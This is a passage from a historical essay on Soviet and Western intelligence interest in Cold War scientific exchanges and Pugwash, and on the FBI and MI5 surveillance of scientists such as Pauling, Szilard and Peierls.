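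The same notes are evidence against the staff's claim that Russell and the Soviet delegation had together set a tone that weakened American resistance. Russell asked Topchiev what he thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev replied that he could not give a correct account because there were no Soviet newspapers in Chirk. Russell was evidently willing to embarrass his guest, and Topchiev did not dare to give an opinion before he knew the party's position.

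The archives also do not show that Pugwash was a front organisation. Moscow did count it as part of its "peace front", along with the World Peace Council and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, and grew more interested in it around 1960, when both of those bodies were in difficulty. The geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov, one of three Soviet members listed on the Pugwash Continuing Committee's 1959 letterhead, later became president of the Soviet Peace Committee. But the Continuing Committee also had British and American members, whom Moscow had not chosen and could not dismiss. Olšáková emphasises Soviet control over the East European committees but writes that Pugwash as a whole was not under Soviet control.

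The staff's remaining claim was that the Americans did not clearly understand how Soviet scientists were tied to their government. Some may well have been naive, and none could have known what the directives contained. But Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born MIT physicist who attended the first conference, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet delegates always represented their government's position. He thought this was mostly an advantage, because talking to them gave Western scientists direct access to Soviet policymakers.

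## What intelligence services gained from meetings and exchanges

A Soviet scientist could carry party directives to a conference without being a spy. He might spend the week arguing for a test ban and report only to his Academy. The espionage charge needs separate evidence, and that evidence differs for the presence of intelligence officers among the visitors, for recruitment and influence, and for the loss of technology. Intelligence officers certainly came, but it is much harder to establish what they obtained.

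### Officers among the visitors

Oleg Kalugin arrived in New York in 1958 with the first students under that year's exchange agreement and enrolled in Columbia University's school of journalism. In memoirs written after the Cold War, he said he had already been a KGB officer at the time. He later returned to the United States under cover as a journalist and a diplomat, and in the 1970s he ran the KGB's foreign counter-intelligence. The accusers were right that the KGB used the exchanges, and it did so from their first year.

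By the early 1980s American officials thought Soviet intelligence commonly used scientific exchanges. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel to study what the Soviet Union was gaining from open science, chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Six members with the highest security clearances heard secret evidence. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, reported that a small percentage of the several thousand Soviets who entered the country each year on exchanges had a known intelligence connection. The share with intelligence tasks was significantly higher among the scientists. A substantial number of these had come on the programme for graduate students and young faculty, the core of the exchanges. The public version of the memorandum gives no figures.

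Official delegations also included intelligence officers. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed cooperation agreements in 1972, Soviet specialists began to tour American firms and laboratories. According to the CIA's *The Farewell Dossier*, about a third of the 100 people in one agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

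A scientist could have an intelligence task without being an officer like Kalugin. The Corson panel's full report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), advised readers to assume that almost all Soviet technical visitors were told before they left what information to look for. They also had to report when they got home, and might lose their next trip if the report was poor. A chemist who reported back in this way was in much the same position as Topchiev, who wrote up every Pugwash conference for his superiors. American counts of visitors with "intelligence roles" could include both the chemist and the trained spy, so they are a poor guide to how many spies there were.

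The later career of Vladimir Pavlichenko, the interpreter at the early Pugwash conferences, supports the suspicions about him. He took a senior post in the United Nations' public information department in New York, and Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who defected in 1978, identified him as a KGB officer. But he moved to the United Nations well after the 1957 conference in Nova Scotia, so his UN post does not show whether he was already a KGB officer at that conference.

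Western officials made similar allegations about the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which opened near Vienna in the early 1970s. Scientists from East and West worked there for months or years on subjects such as energy and water supply. The institute's chairman, Jermen Gvishiani, was also a deputy head of the State Committee for Science and Technology in Moscow. The CIA described this committee as the main organiser of Soviet scientific agreements with the West. When the committee could not get a technology legally, it asked the intelligence services to obtain it secretly.

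Washington had reason to worry about Gvishiani's two posts even without secret sources. Officials also alleged that some of the institute's Soviet staff worked for the KGB. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration withdrew government support, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American membership with private money. The allegations were grounds for treating the institute as a security risk, but they are not evidence that its research, most of which was open, helped the Soviet Union build a weapon.

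### Recruitment and influence

The clearest case of recruitment through an exchange also comes from Kalugin's memoirs. While at Columbia on a student visa, he met by chance a Russian-speaking engineer who worked for Thiokol, which made solid rocket fuel. The engineer, who was neither a classmate nor a professor, agreed to help and became a valuable source. The KGB gave him the code name "Cook". An officer at the Soviet mission to the United Nations might have met him too, but would have had more trouble passing as a harmless acquaintance.

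Stanislav Levchenko's account suggests that conferences were not well suited to recruitment because it took repeated contact. In his testimony to the House intelligence committee (*Soviet Active Measures*, 1982), he said that he recruited four agents during more than four years in Tokyo. By 1979 he was handling ten agents and potential agents and holding 20 to 25 secret meetings with them a month. Those he described were mostly journalists and politicians. An officer could meet a physicist at a Pugwash conference and note his opinions and weaknesses, but even a long conference, such as the one at Lac Beauport in 1958, lasted only twelve days. Somebody would then have had to cultivate the physicist in his own country.

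The CIA's best-known American case of the period began between neighbours, not at a scientific meeting. William Bell, a radar engineer at a defence company who was short of money, became friends with a neighbour who shared his interest in sport. The neighbour was a Polish intelligence officer posing as a vice-president of a machinery firm. Bell received about $110,000 over three years for more than twenty secret reports on future weapons.

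Levchenko's earlier work shows that an intelligence service could gather information from meetings without recruiting anyone. In the mid-1960s, before he joined the KGB, he interpreted for most of the Japanese peace delegations that visited the Soviet Union. Japanese activists who talked freely to him did not know that he was collecting information on the Japanese left and passing it to the Soviet party's International Department. He then visited Japan about twelve times with Soviet delegations.

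In the Heritage Foundation report listed under Phillips, Levchenko quoted the defector Galina Orionova as saying that staff at Moscow's Institute of the USA and Canada relied mainly on Western newspapers, journals and books, but also used what visiting American scholars told them. Levchenko did not name any visitor whom the KGB had recruited using the details it kept on visitors.

Theodor Němec of the Czechoslovak Pugwash committee was an agent, but he already answered to a communist state. No opened archive or defector seems to have shown that the KGB recruited a Western scientist at a Pugwash conference. This is only weak evidence that it never did, because the foreign intelligence files in Moscow remain closed and defectors usually know only the cases they worked on.

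Influence is even harder to prove than recruitment. A physicist who came home from a conference opposed to nuclear tests might have opposed them before he went, as most of those at Pugwash had. The KGB's own claims of success are not much help. Levchenko described officers spreading a false story in Tokyo about a dispute among China's leaders over the attack on Vietnam. The KGB counted the operation as a success because it believed the story would make Japanese leaders doubt the stability of Deng Xiaoping's position, but it does not seem to have had evidence that they did. A KGB report that a Western scientist had come round to the Soviet view should be read with the same caution.

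### The American estimates of 1982

When Reagan took office, the accusers were starting to worry more about technology than about statements on disarmament. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote in January 1982 that the Soviet Union exploited scientific exchanges in a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to improve its armed forces. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network abroad to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". The National Academies quote both men to explain why the Corson panel was needed.

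The CIA wrote in a public report in April 1982 that Soviet candidates for exchanges had nearly always proposed research in fields with direct military uses where the Soviet Union lagged. In each of the previous two years, officials had judged more than a third of the 50 proposals for the graduate student and young faculty programme completely unacceptable because of the technology that might be lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints the report.

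The report's main example was a Soviet scientist who got himself assigned to work on fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. The CIA believed that he "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons. The guess was reasonable given his speciality, but the agency did not say it had traced anything he learned to a Soviet weapon. It similarly inferred that a high percentage of other visitors would probably work on military projects because their fields had military importance.

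Critics also explained why a visit could be more useful than reading journals. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* pointed out that Americans published so much that Soviet scientists had trouble identifying promising lines of research and laboratories worth watching. A colleague working among Americans could help them do so. The Corson panel took a similar concern seriously, noting that scientific papers generally leave out the practical know-how that a visitor picks up by taking part in an experiment over several months.

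This argument applies much more strongly to a long stay in a laboratory than to Pugwash. But it is about what could happen, and American intelligence officials thought that exchanges had so far contributed little. The CIA's report attributed the "overwhelming majority" of militarily significant acquisitions to the Soviet and East European intelligence services, but it gave no percentage and did not explain the basis for this conclusion.

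Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee on 11 May that the intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology (Inman 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*). Most of the rest came from legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations, and "only a small percentage" from direct exchanges by scientists and students. The 70 per cent included material that the services had collected openly, although people often read it as the share that was stolen. Inman did not say how the agency had calculated the figure.

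In another appearance before Congress, Inman called scientific papers a "very small part of the problem" but still urged scientists to censor some of their papers voluntarily, Hilts reported in the *Washington Post* (*Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*). Because Inman wanted tighter control over science, he had no obvious reason to understate the losses from it.

### The Corson panel

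The whole panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and an interagency committee on technology transfer. The six members with higher clearances met intelligence officials twice more, in May and June 1982. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American military technology, but that scientific communication, including contact with universities, appeared to account for only "a very small part" of it. None of the well-documented cases of serious loss involved open scientific communication.

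Nearly all the specific evidence about scientists concerned visitors who had broken the rules. Some had studied subjects outside their agreed field, tried to evade travel limits, or spent long hours in the library on unrelated material. One or two had taken part in clearly illegal intelligence work. Deutch and colleagues found these episodes disturbing but could not connect them to any identifiable Soviet weapon. They also thought some intelligence officers misunderstood research, because an American scientist who spent too long in the library would look suspicious by the same standard.

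The Academy had a stake in the question because it ran its own exchange with the Soviet Academy. But the six members who saw the most secret evidence included James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, and Samuel Phillips, a retired general who had headed the National Security Agency. They were unlikely to dismiss a threat to American weapons out of loyalty to the exchanges.

A more serious weakness is that the panel's estimate was not independent of Inman's. The panel cited his testimony for both the 70 per cent figure and the small share from exchanges, and it relied on briefings from the agencies whose work he described, so where the panel and the CIA agreed, they were largely using the same information.

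The panel acknowledged that this information was poor. The interagency committee had begun work only in late 1981. To measure a loss properly, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon. The National Academies report that officials had plenty of evidence of Soviet attempts to get technology but only fragmentary evidence of its military effect. The panel accepted that its failure to find damage was "open to varying interpretations".

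Government screening may also partly explain the small losses. Since the mid-1950s an interagency committee had examined proposed visits from communist countries and advised officials to change or refuse some of them. It formally reviewed about 7 per cent of the programmes it saw and found a significant problem in about a third of those, or roughly 2 per cent of the total. The CIA's figure for unacceptable proposals was far higher, at a third, because it came from a single programme of 50 people that attracted Soviet engineers and physicists. The panel's finding therefore supports exchanges with screening, but does not show that the United States could safely have admitted everyone.

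A National Academies panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, have direct military uses or involve production methods, offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon, and be unavailable from any country with weaker controls. Soon after the panel finished deliberating, the Defense Department went further, warning speakers at a San Diego optics conference attended by Soviet and East European visitors that their unclassified talks might break export rules or their contracts. The organisers lost more than 150 of 626 papers, mostly by government employees or researchers with defence funding.

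### The Soviet figures behind the 1985 report

French intelligence already had much better evidence from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel it had recruited in 1981 and called "Farewell". Gus Weiss, who had worked on the problem at the White House, writes in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that Vetrov photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents on the collection of Western technology. The documents allowed American analysts to use Soviet statistics instead of their own estimates.

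The Office of the Secretary of Defense published many of these statistics in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western equipment and documents to the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised arms production. The commission set priorities, allocated money and assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) and other bodies. Each year it assessed what they had delivered. Between 1976 and 1980 it counted more than 3,500 requests as fully satisfied.

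The Soviet and East European intelligence services fulfilled 60 to 70 per cent of the requests, and about 90 per cent of those the Soviets considered most significant for military research. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which worked mainly through open contacts at scientific, academic and business meetings, fulfilled about 20 per cent of all requests but only about 5 per cent of the most significant.

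| Estimate | Evidence | Share from the intelligence services | Share from scientific contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA report reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, April 1982 | Secret intelligence, with no explanation of the method | "Overwhelming majority" | No figure |
| Inman, May 1982 | CIA analysis, with no explanation of the method | About 70 per cent, including open collection | "Only a small percentage" |
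| Corson panel of the National Academies, 1982 | Secret briefings and Inman's testimony | About 70 per cent, from Inman | "A very small part" |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Soviet documents from Vetrov and other intelligence | 60 to 70 per cent of requests, and 90 per cent of the most significant | No separate figure; the Academy and two state committees satisfied about 20 per cent of requests, and 5 per cent of the most significant |

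The Soviet figures show which organisation delivered an item but not how it was obtained, so the 5 per cent does not measure what the United States lost through exchanges. Anything collected by a KGB officer posing as an exchange scientist would have counted towards the KGB's total, while a machine that an Academy official bought at a trade fair would have counted towards the Academy's. The true share from scientific contact could be higher or lower than 5 per cent.

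According to the Pentagon, Soviet officials had picked out at least 35 technical conferences around the world as useful sources, on subjects such as radar, lasers and integrated optics. By their estimate, the information that the KGB and GRU collected at the most valuable ones saved about 100 man-years of military research. Documents the same services obtained on the American F-18 fighter's radar probably saved more than a thousand. These conferences dealt with engineering, and Pugwash was not among those the Pentagon named.

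The Pentagon also found that the number of American universities on Soviet lists had risen from about 20 to more than 60, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among the most frequent targets. The Soviets mostly wanted applied technology and engineering from the universities, which supports the CIA's complaint about the subjects that exchange candidates proposed. But analysts found only a rough match between these lists and the backgrounds of visiting scientists, and they had little evidence that Moscow had told particular scientists to collect information for military projects.

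Illegal trade was a much bigger problem than the visitors. The Pentagon counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics that the Soviet Union had acquired since the early 1970s, much of it through false export papers and front companies. One West German dealer, Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms. Moscow also made large legal purchases, including over $1.5 billion of American and West European equipment for a truck factory on the Kama river. By 1981 the factory was supplying the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

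In 1987 another Academy panel reviewed this evidence in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*. The panel called the Farewell papers remarkable but warned that Soviet officials might have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. The KGB's chairman, Chebrikov (1986), had the same incentive when he sent Mikhail Gorbachev his *Report on the work of the USSR Committee for State Security* in February 1986. It covered the KGB's work over the previous year, including industrial espionage.

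The 1987 panel considered espionage the most important way the West lost technology. It thought that Soviet civilian technology with military uses was still five to ten years behind the West's and not catching up. If the Soviet services inflated their results, they might have exaggerated what they got from conferences as well as what they stole. The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter export controls when it published the figures. Neither the Soviet services nor the Pentagon had a reason to play down the losses, which makes the small share from open contacts more credible.

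### The American side

American agencies also sought information from scientists who travelled. From 1950 the State Department collected it from American scientists returning from abroad and sent science attachés to European capitals, while the CIA questioned civilian scientists after their trips. Distillations' *Spying in Plain Sight* (2020) judges that both efforts failed to produce useful scientific intelligence. One reason was that the government wanted its scientists to talk to communists but then suspected those who did. In 1954, for example, two FBI men questioned Jeffries Wyman, the science attaché in Paris, about whom he had been meeting.

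The exchanges later produced better intelligence. Deutch and colleagues wrote that American participants had supplied "significant intelligence reporting of Soviet military technology". They thought information flowed more evenly between senior scientists than between junior ones, although the Soviet side might have gained some advantage by selecting and briefing its visitors. The Soviets gained more overall, but the subpanel attributed this to the American lead in most fields of science rather than to organised collection.

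The CIA also secretly funded some of the organisations in which intellectuals met. It sponsored academic conferences, and from 1951 to 1967 it funded and controlled the Asia Foundation, supposedly a private charity. In early 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the agency had been funding the National Student Association, the main organisation of American students. Journalists then traced CIA money through charitable foundations to many other groups, including the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which published magazines and held conferences for anti-communist writers and scholars. In March President Johnson accepted a recommendation to end secret government support for educational and voluntary organisations.

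The disclosures were awkward for those who had accused Pugwash of being a Soviet front, since the Asia Foundation was as much a front organisation as the World Peace Council. Western officials had called such arrangements typical of communists. As with the peace movement, secret money did not mean that everyone who attended a conference or wrote an article was following orders.

Bernard Feld, the chairman of the American Pugwash group, was relieved that the disclosures about CIA funding had not touched Pugwash. Linus Pauling, whom the organisers had kept away from the Moscow conference, claimed that Pugwash had taken CIA money too, but nothing supports his claim. Feld's assurance is not conclusive, because the CIA used foundations so that recipients would not necessarily know where the money came from. The group's shortage of money is better evidence that it had no secret CIA funding, since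 with such funding its fund-raisers would presumably not have had to turn to Cyrus Eaton again in 1967.

The Soviet Union was behind in most technologies and used these contacts to look for designs, methods and advice on what to copy. The Americans needed to find out about a closed country, and the Corson panel said that scientific contacts gave them access to Soviet work in many fields and useful insights into Soviet institutions. A visitor to a Soviet laboratory could see what equipment it had and which colleagues were missing. Soviet analysts could learn much of the same about American laboratories from an American library.

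Nobody can say with confidence which side gained more. The best Soviet evidence is the papers that one officer was able to photograph, and they deal with technology, not with what the KGB learned about American politics or people. The American agencies have published even less about their own gains, and the subpanel's unclassified memorandum covers them in one sentence.

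## FBI surveillance and the price paid by American scientists

The FBI had good reason to watch Soviet visitors, because a few, such as the exchange student Oleg Kalugin, were KGB officers. It also kept files on American scientists and their organisations, used informants, and questioned people, including the American science attaché in Paris, about their foreign contacts.

The bureau's authority for this work came mainly from presidents. In 1936 Franklin Roosevelt asked its director, J. Edgar Hoover, to gather intelligence on communists and fascists, and Harry Truman's 1947 loyalty programme gave it the job of checking federal employees. The Church Committee, which later investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate, found that the Cold War had added to the FBI's domestic duties. It also cited a 1944 Justice Department memorandum advising that courts could admit evidence from a hidden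 microphone even if agents had trespassed to plant it.

### The files on FAS and Szilard

Historians have used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain many of the FBI's papers on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which veterans of the wartime bomb project helped found. According to FAS's *The Early FAS and the FBI*, people whose names the bureau has blacked out reported on the group's activities. They may have been members, or outsiders who came to note who attended. Their work was probably easy, because FAS did nothing in secret.

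The Navy's research office in San Francisco also sent one of its scientists, apparently against his wishes, to join the local chapter and report on it. The FBI seems to have resented this, because the file also holds a soothing letter to Hoover from the head of naval intelligence. Another informant wrote that a group of scientists at the National Bureau of Standards often expressed opinions "on the fringe of pinkishness".

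Willard Libby, a chemist who served on the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) opposed the government on several points. He asked whether the attorney general had ever considered putting FAS on the official list of subversive organisations. In a memorandum on how to answer him, the FBI noted that it had investigated FAS and had not found that communists controlled it or that it took a pro-communist line.

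FAS has an interest in telling this story, but the verdict came from the FBI, which under Hoover was not known for leniency towards the left. Some of the worst suspicions in the file came from other parts of the government. Officials also worried about an FAS questionnaire that asked scientists about their trouble with security clearances and how much secret work they did. Many thought the second question broke the security laws. The government later accepted many of FAS's recommendations on clearances.

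Leo Szilard, who in 1958 proposed the private talks that Topchiev took to Khrushchev, had attracted suspicion since the war. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the military head of the bomb project, drafted a letter that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposed interning him until the war ended. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, a hasty telegram from the physicist Arthur Compton stopped Groves from sending it. Groves kept Szilard under surveillance throughout the war, although security officials recommended in June 1943 that he end it. The FBI also watched Szilard, his biographer William Lanouette told the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

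In 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, a former KGB officer, claimed in a book that Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. The FBI reviewed its files, including secret ones, and reported that it had no credible evidence that any of the four had spied for any foreign power. The bureau would have been embarrassed to have missed such famous spies, but Les Aspin, who chaired the president's intelligence advisory board, also said that none of the four appeared on secret lists of people who had helped the Soviets obtain atomic secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Clears Top Physicists of Passing A-Bomb Secrets* (1995). The FBI's statement covered all spying, not just atomic spying, so it also applies to the years when Szilard was writing to Khrushchev.

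### The British watch on atomic scientists

Britain's Security Service, MI5, also watched scientists closely, but more discreetly. On 3 February 1950, the day the public learned of Klaus Fuchs's arrest, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists to see how they reacted. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, use MI5's files to trace what happened to some of Fuchs's colleagues.

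Rudolf Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the bomb project, had been a suspect in 1949, when MI5 was looking for a member of the British team in America who had passed documents to the Soviets. On the day Fuchs's arrest became news, officers listening to Peierls's telephone heard his wife, Genia, ask whether Peierls was in the same danger. MI5 came to believe that he was loyal, but in 1957 he lost access to secret papers at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, because the Americans distrusted him. He resigned as a consultant and returned in 1963.

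Boris Davison, a senior scientist at Harwell, had grown up in Russia, and his parents still lived there. MI5 read his mail for a year and found nothing incriminating, and in January 1951 Clement Attlee, the prime minister, personally accepted the political risk of keeping him. Winston Churchill's government eased him out to a university post in 1953, and the *Daily Express* published the story. When he left for a job in Canada in 1954, Harwell's security officer wrote, "May he now be left in peace," and an MI5 official agreed.

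Eric Burhop and Cecil Powell, who helped to start Pugwash, also suffered. Burhop got his passport back only on condition that he consult the Foreign Office before travelling to any Soviet-bloc country. In 1953 the Foreign Office withdrew Powell's invitation to lecture at German universities because of his links with the peace movement. In 1964 Parliament learned that, since the Fuchs case, the government had moved twelve civil servants and atomic scientists from their posts because they were foreign-born or had relatives behind the Iron Curtain.

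British scientists rarely faced the public questioning that some Americans did, but those who did not know what officials suspected them of could not defend themselves. Peierls learned only later that his trouble at Harwell had started in Washington. Kassimeris and Price think the officials' caution was understandable after Fuchs, though it often meant treating people as guilty until they proved their innocence.

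Vetting may even have led Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell in Britain, to defect to the Soviet Union in 1950. He later said that witch-hunts and pressure from the security services had driven him to it. He had reason to blame others for his decision, but Kassimeris and Price note that neither MI5 nor the FBI ever found conclusive evidence that he had been a spy.

### Linus Pauling before the subcommittee

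Linus Pauling fought the accusers more openly than any other scientist in the United States. He had been a vice-president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, and in 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy accused him of belonging to numerous communist fronts. At about that time the California Institute of Technology, where he taught, set up two committees to consider whether it had grounds to dismiss him. Pauling also lost his security clearance and some government research grants, his biographer Tom Hager writes in *The Price of Controversy*. After twenty years the FBI had found no evidence that Pauling had ever joined the Communist Party.

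In 1952 the State Department refused him a passport three times, then gave him one limited to England and France. Meanwhile, Soviet chemists were denouncing his theory of how atoms bond, as Allison (1960) pointed out in *Outspoken Scientist*, a profile for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

On 15 January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. It carried 9,235 scientists' signatures, about two fifths of them from communist countries, and the total later reached 11,021. In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee subpoenaed him to testify on "Communist participation in, or support of, a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing", according to *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (1960), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

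Pauling appeared on 21 June. He agreed to name the people he had written to, but not those who had helped collect signatures. Time quoted him as saying that the names "would be used for reprisals against idealistic, high-minded workers for peace". Because he appealed to conscience rather than a constitutional privilege, he risked a citation for contempt of Congress and prison. The subcommittee told him to come back with the names in August, then granted a delay. When he returned on 11 October, the senators did not press him for the names.

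Three days later a newspaper published *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960), a letter from Senator Dodd, the subcommittee's acting chairman. Dodd wrote that he wanted to know whether communists had played a substantial part in organising the petition and whether they had used it for Soviet propaganda. He said he was not investigating Pauling's opinions on testing. Dodd said the subcommittee needed the original signatures and the letters in which helpers had sent them to Pauling, because Pauling had given the United Nations typed lists. He called the fear of reprisals "preposterous", because many Americans shared Pauling's view of testing and many of the helpers were foreigners. He argued that a petition was a public act and that its organisers had no right to anonymity.

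Dodd had reason to doubt a typed list of names, but he could have checked it by writing to a sample of the signatories, without learning who had collected the signatures. His assurance about reprisals was worth little because he could speak only for the subcommittee. Pauling had lost grants, a security clearance and the freedom to travel, although nobody had shown that he was a communist. An American who had helped him collect signatures and had no Nobel Prize would have been easier to punish.

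In March 1961 the subcommittee issued a report, *Testimony of Linus Pauling, June 21 and Oct. 11, 1960*, which included separate views from Senator Kenneth Keating. The report accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that communists had exploited the petition as part of a fraudulent Soviet "peace offensive" (The Press reported this briefly in *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961)). The charge of bias concerned Pauling's opinions, which Dodd had said were not under investigation. The allegation about the petition was probably true, since the Soviet government also wanted a test ban, but communists could exploit the petition without having organised it.

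Pauling also sued publishers for libel. His papers at Oregon State University include files on cases against the Bellingham Publishing Company and the *Globe-Democrat*, a St Louis newspaper. He also sued the conservative magazine *National Review*. A June 1962 article in the papers is titled "One Down, Three to Go", which suggests that he had by then won or settled one of four cases. In April 1966 he told Bernard Feld that Rotblat's history of Pugwash had been useful in the *National Review* suit.

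In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a public official suing for libel must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts extended the rule to other public figures, and Pauling, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963, was one. Paul Rubinson, in Kraft and Sachse's volume, says that Pauling's libel suits succeeded at first but floundered after the ruling.

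Pauling's experience was not typical, and his isolation came only partly from fear. Allison wrote that many of Pauling's scientific colleagues treated him with caution because they thought mass petitions were useless or believed scientists lost influence when they backed utopian solutions.

### Visas, opposition and money

The government could also keep foreign scientists out. In July 1958 the French scientist Michel Magat had invitations to speak at a radiation conference in Burlington, Vermont, and to the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. American officials delayed his visa until it was too late for him to travel. They had refused him a visa in 1952 because of what he called his "pacifist activities", and he suspected a connection. He asked Rabinowitch whether it was "proper" to hold international conferences in a country that might exclude some of the specialists. Rubinson relies on Magat's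 letter, so the officials' reason remains unknown.

American officials had also refused Peierls a visa before MI5 vouched for him. Pugwash met at Stowe, Vermont, in 1961 and did not meet in the United States again until 1970. American visa policy made it harder to invite everyone to the United States, yet critics objected when Pugwash met in communist countries.

Suspicion had less to do with the opposition that Rabinowitch recorded among American scientists. Thirteen of 66 National Academy members were opposed, and the reasons he reported for them did not include fear of the FBI. His letter on the results dates from January 1958, more than three years before the Senate staff published their analysis of Pugwash.

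Rotblat found similar opposition in Britain, which had no such public investigations. In his survey of British scientists, 48 per cent favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent were against it and 25 per cent were indifferent. Asked why they had ignored an earlier questionnaire, 17.5 per cent said they did not want to be involved in anything political. The British and American samples are too different to compare closely, but scientists could clearly be wary without a Senate investigation.

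In 1963 the leaders of American Pugwash estimated that they needed $50,000 a year, and they set out to raise $200,000 from foundations. They approached about thirty. Fifteen soon turned out to be "flops", in Feld's word, and seven of the nine still undecided later refused. In most years the group managed on roughly half of what it wanted. In 1964 it received $21,000, spent all but $500, and could send only $3,900 of a planned $8,000 to the Pugwash office in London. Past participants did little to help, with fourteen of them giving just over $850 in total that year.

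The foundations gave ordinary reasons for refusing. The Rockefeller Foundation said it did not support conferences, and the Sloan Foundation said other projects had priority. A foundation that feared Congress would probably not have said so in a letter, and Harrison Brown thought in 1964 that the larger foundations were "jittery and reluctant to help". After the 1960 Moscow conference, the Ford Foundation told the American group to replace Rabinowitch with someone more "reliable", such as Paul Doty. The group kept Rabinowitch, and Ford helped pay for the Stowe conference anyway. At one point in the mid-1960s, Ford gave about $20,000 a year.

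Other evidence suggests that donors had different priorities. In 1965 Feld wrote that "most of our old supporters are now spending their money on Civil Rights". A year earlier Agnes Meyer, a private donor, had declined to give to Pugwash because she had just given $2,500 to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin*, so his politics had evidently not deterred her. In 1966 a Pugwash staff member listed foundations as "good guys" and "bad guys" and counted Rockefeller and Sloan among the good guys, although both had turned the group down.

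The shortage lasted into the years of better relations with Moscow. In 1972, when the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences, Feld described the group as "just barely solvent". He blamed inflation and the end of a Ford grant.

The clearest financial cost of suspicion was the loss of Cyrus Eaton as a patron, after the organisers broke with him over his pro-Soviet reputation. President Johnson's coolness may also have discouraged donors, but it does not appear in any of the replies that Rubinson quotes. Rubinson writes that anti-communism "must have had at least a small part" in giving Pugwash a bad image among American officials, and his evidence about the foundations does not support a stronger claim.

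### The FBI in the libraries

From the 1960s the FBI also asked librarians to watch for Soviet-bloc agents among their readers. Under its Library Awareness Program, FBI agents visited at least 21 libraries and asked staff to report "suspicious" users or people with foreign-sounding names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes*. Two agents told an engineering librarian at the University of California, Los Angeles, that it was her patriotic duty to tell them what a visiting foreign student was reading. She said the information was confidential.

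The FBI could point to the case of Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who had recruited a student at the Queens College library in New York to help him gather information. Thomas DuHadway, an FBI intelligence official, conceded that 90 per cent of what the Russians collected in the United States was open to anyone. He said the FBI did not mind that but wanted to know who was collecting and what they were after. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Libraries and Gumshoes* answered that agents with good reason to suspect a reader should ask a court for the library's records.

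The Zakharov case is a weak argument for questioning librarians. The student was cooperating with the FBI, which arrested Zakharov in 1986 without any librarian having to hand over a reader's records. The programme also treated foreign scientists as suspects because of their names and their interest in technical books, an interest any engineering student would share.

After librarians exposed the programme in 1987, the FBI said it was limited to the New York area. A witness told a House subcommittee in June 1988 that eighteen libraries had reported FBI approaches, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) noted that the testimony contradicted the bureau. Senator Patrick Leahy said the bureau's techniques "seemed more likely to harass innocent Americans" than to fight crime, according to College & Research Libraries News.

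The FBI then investigated its critics. According to an internal memorandum of February 1989, it checked 266 people to find out whether a Soviet active measures campaign was behind the complaints. A spokesman called the checks "minimal". The FBI was reasoning like the Senate staff who in 1961 had taken Soviet approval of Pugwash as a sign of Soviet control. American librarians had their own reasons to protect their readers' privacy, though the KGB no doubt welcomed criticism of the FBI. The Los Angeles Times did not report that the checks had linked any of the critics to Moscow.

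### Whether the scrutiny achieved anything

A defender of the scrutiny could argue that it made Pugwash more careful. The American organisers gave up a compromising patron, spread their fund-raising over many small donors and thought harder about whom to invite. In March 1967 Feld assured Rotblat that they were keeping the list of American participants "clean", although he was worried about the CIA at the time. Feld's MIT colleague Alexander Rich recalled that the group had once turned down a man who reportedly lived entirely on CIA money.

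This care helped the group's reputation more than its security. In 1960 the same wish to look respectable had led the organisers to choose Pavlichenko, who was suspected of working for the KGB, for their secretarial work. It had also led them to keep Pauling away from Moscow, although the FBI had no evidence that Pauling was a communist.

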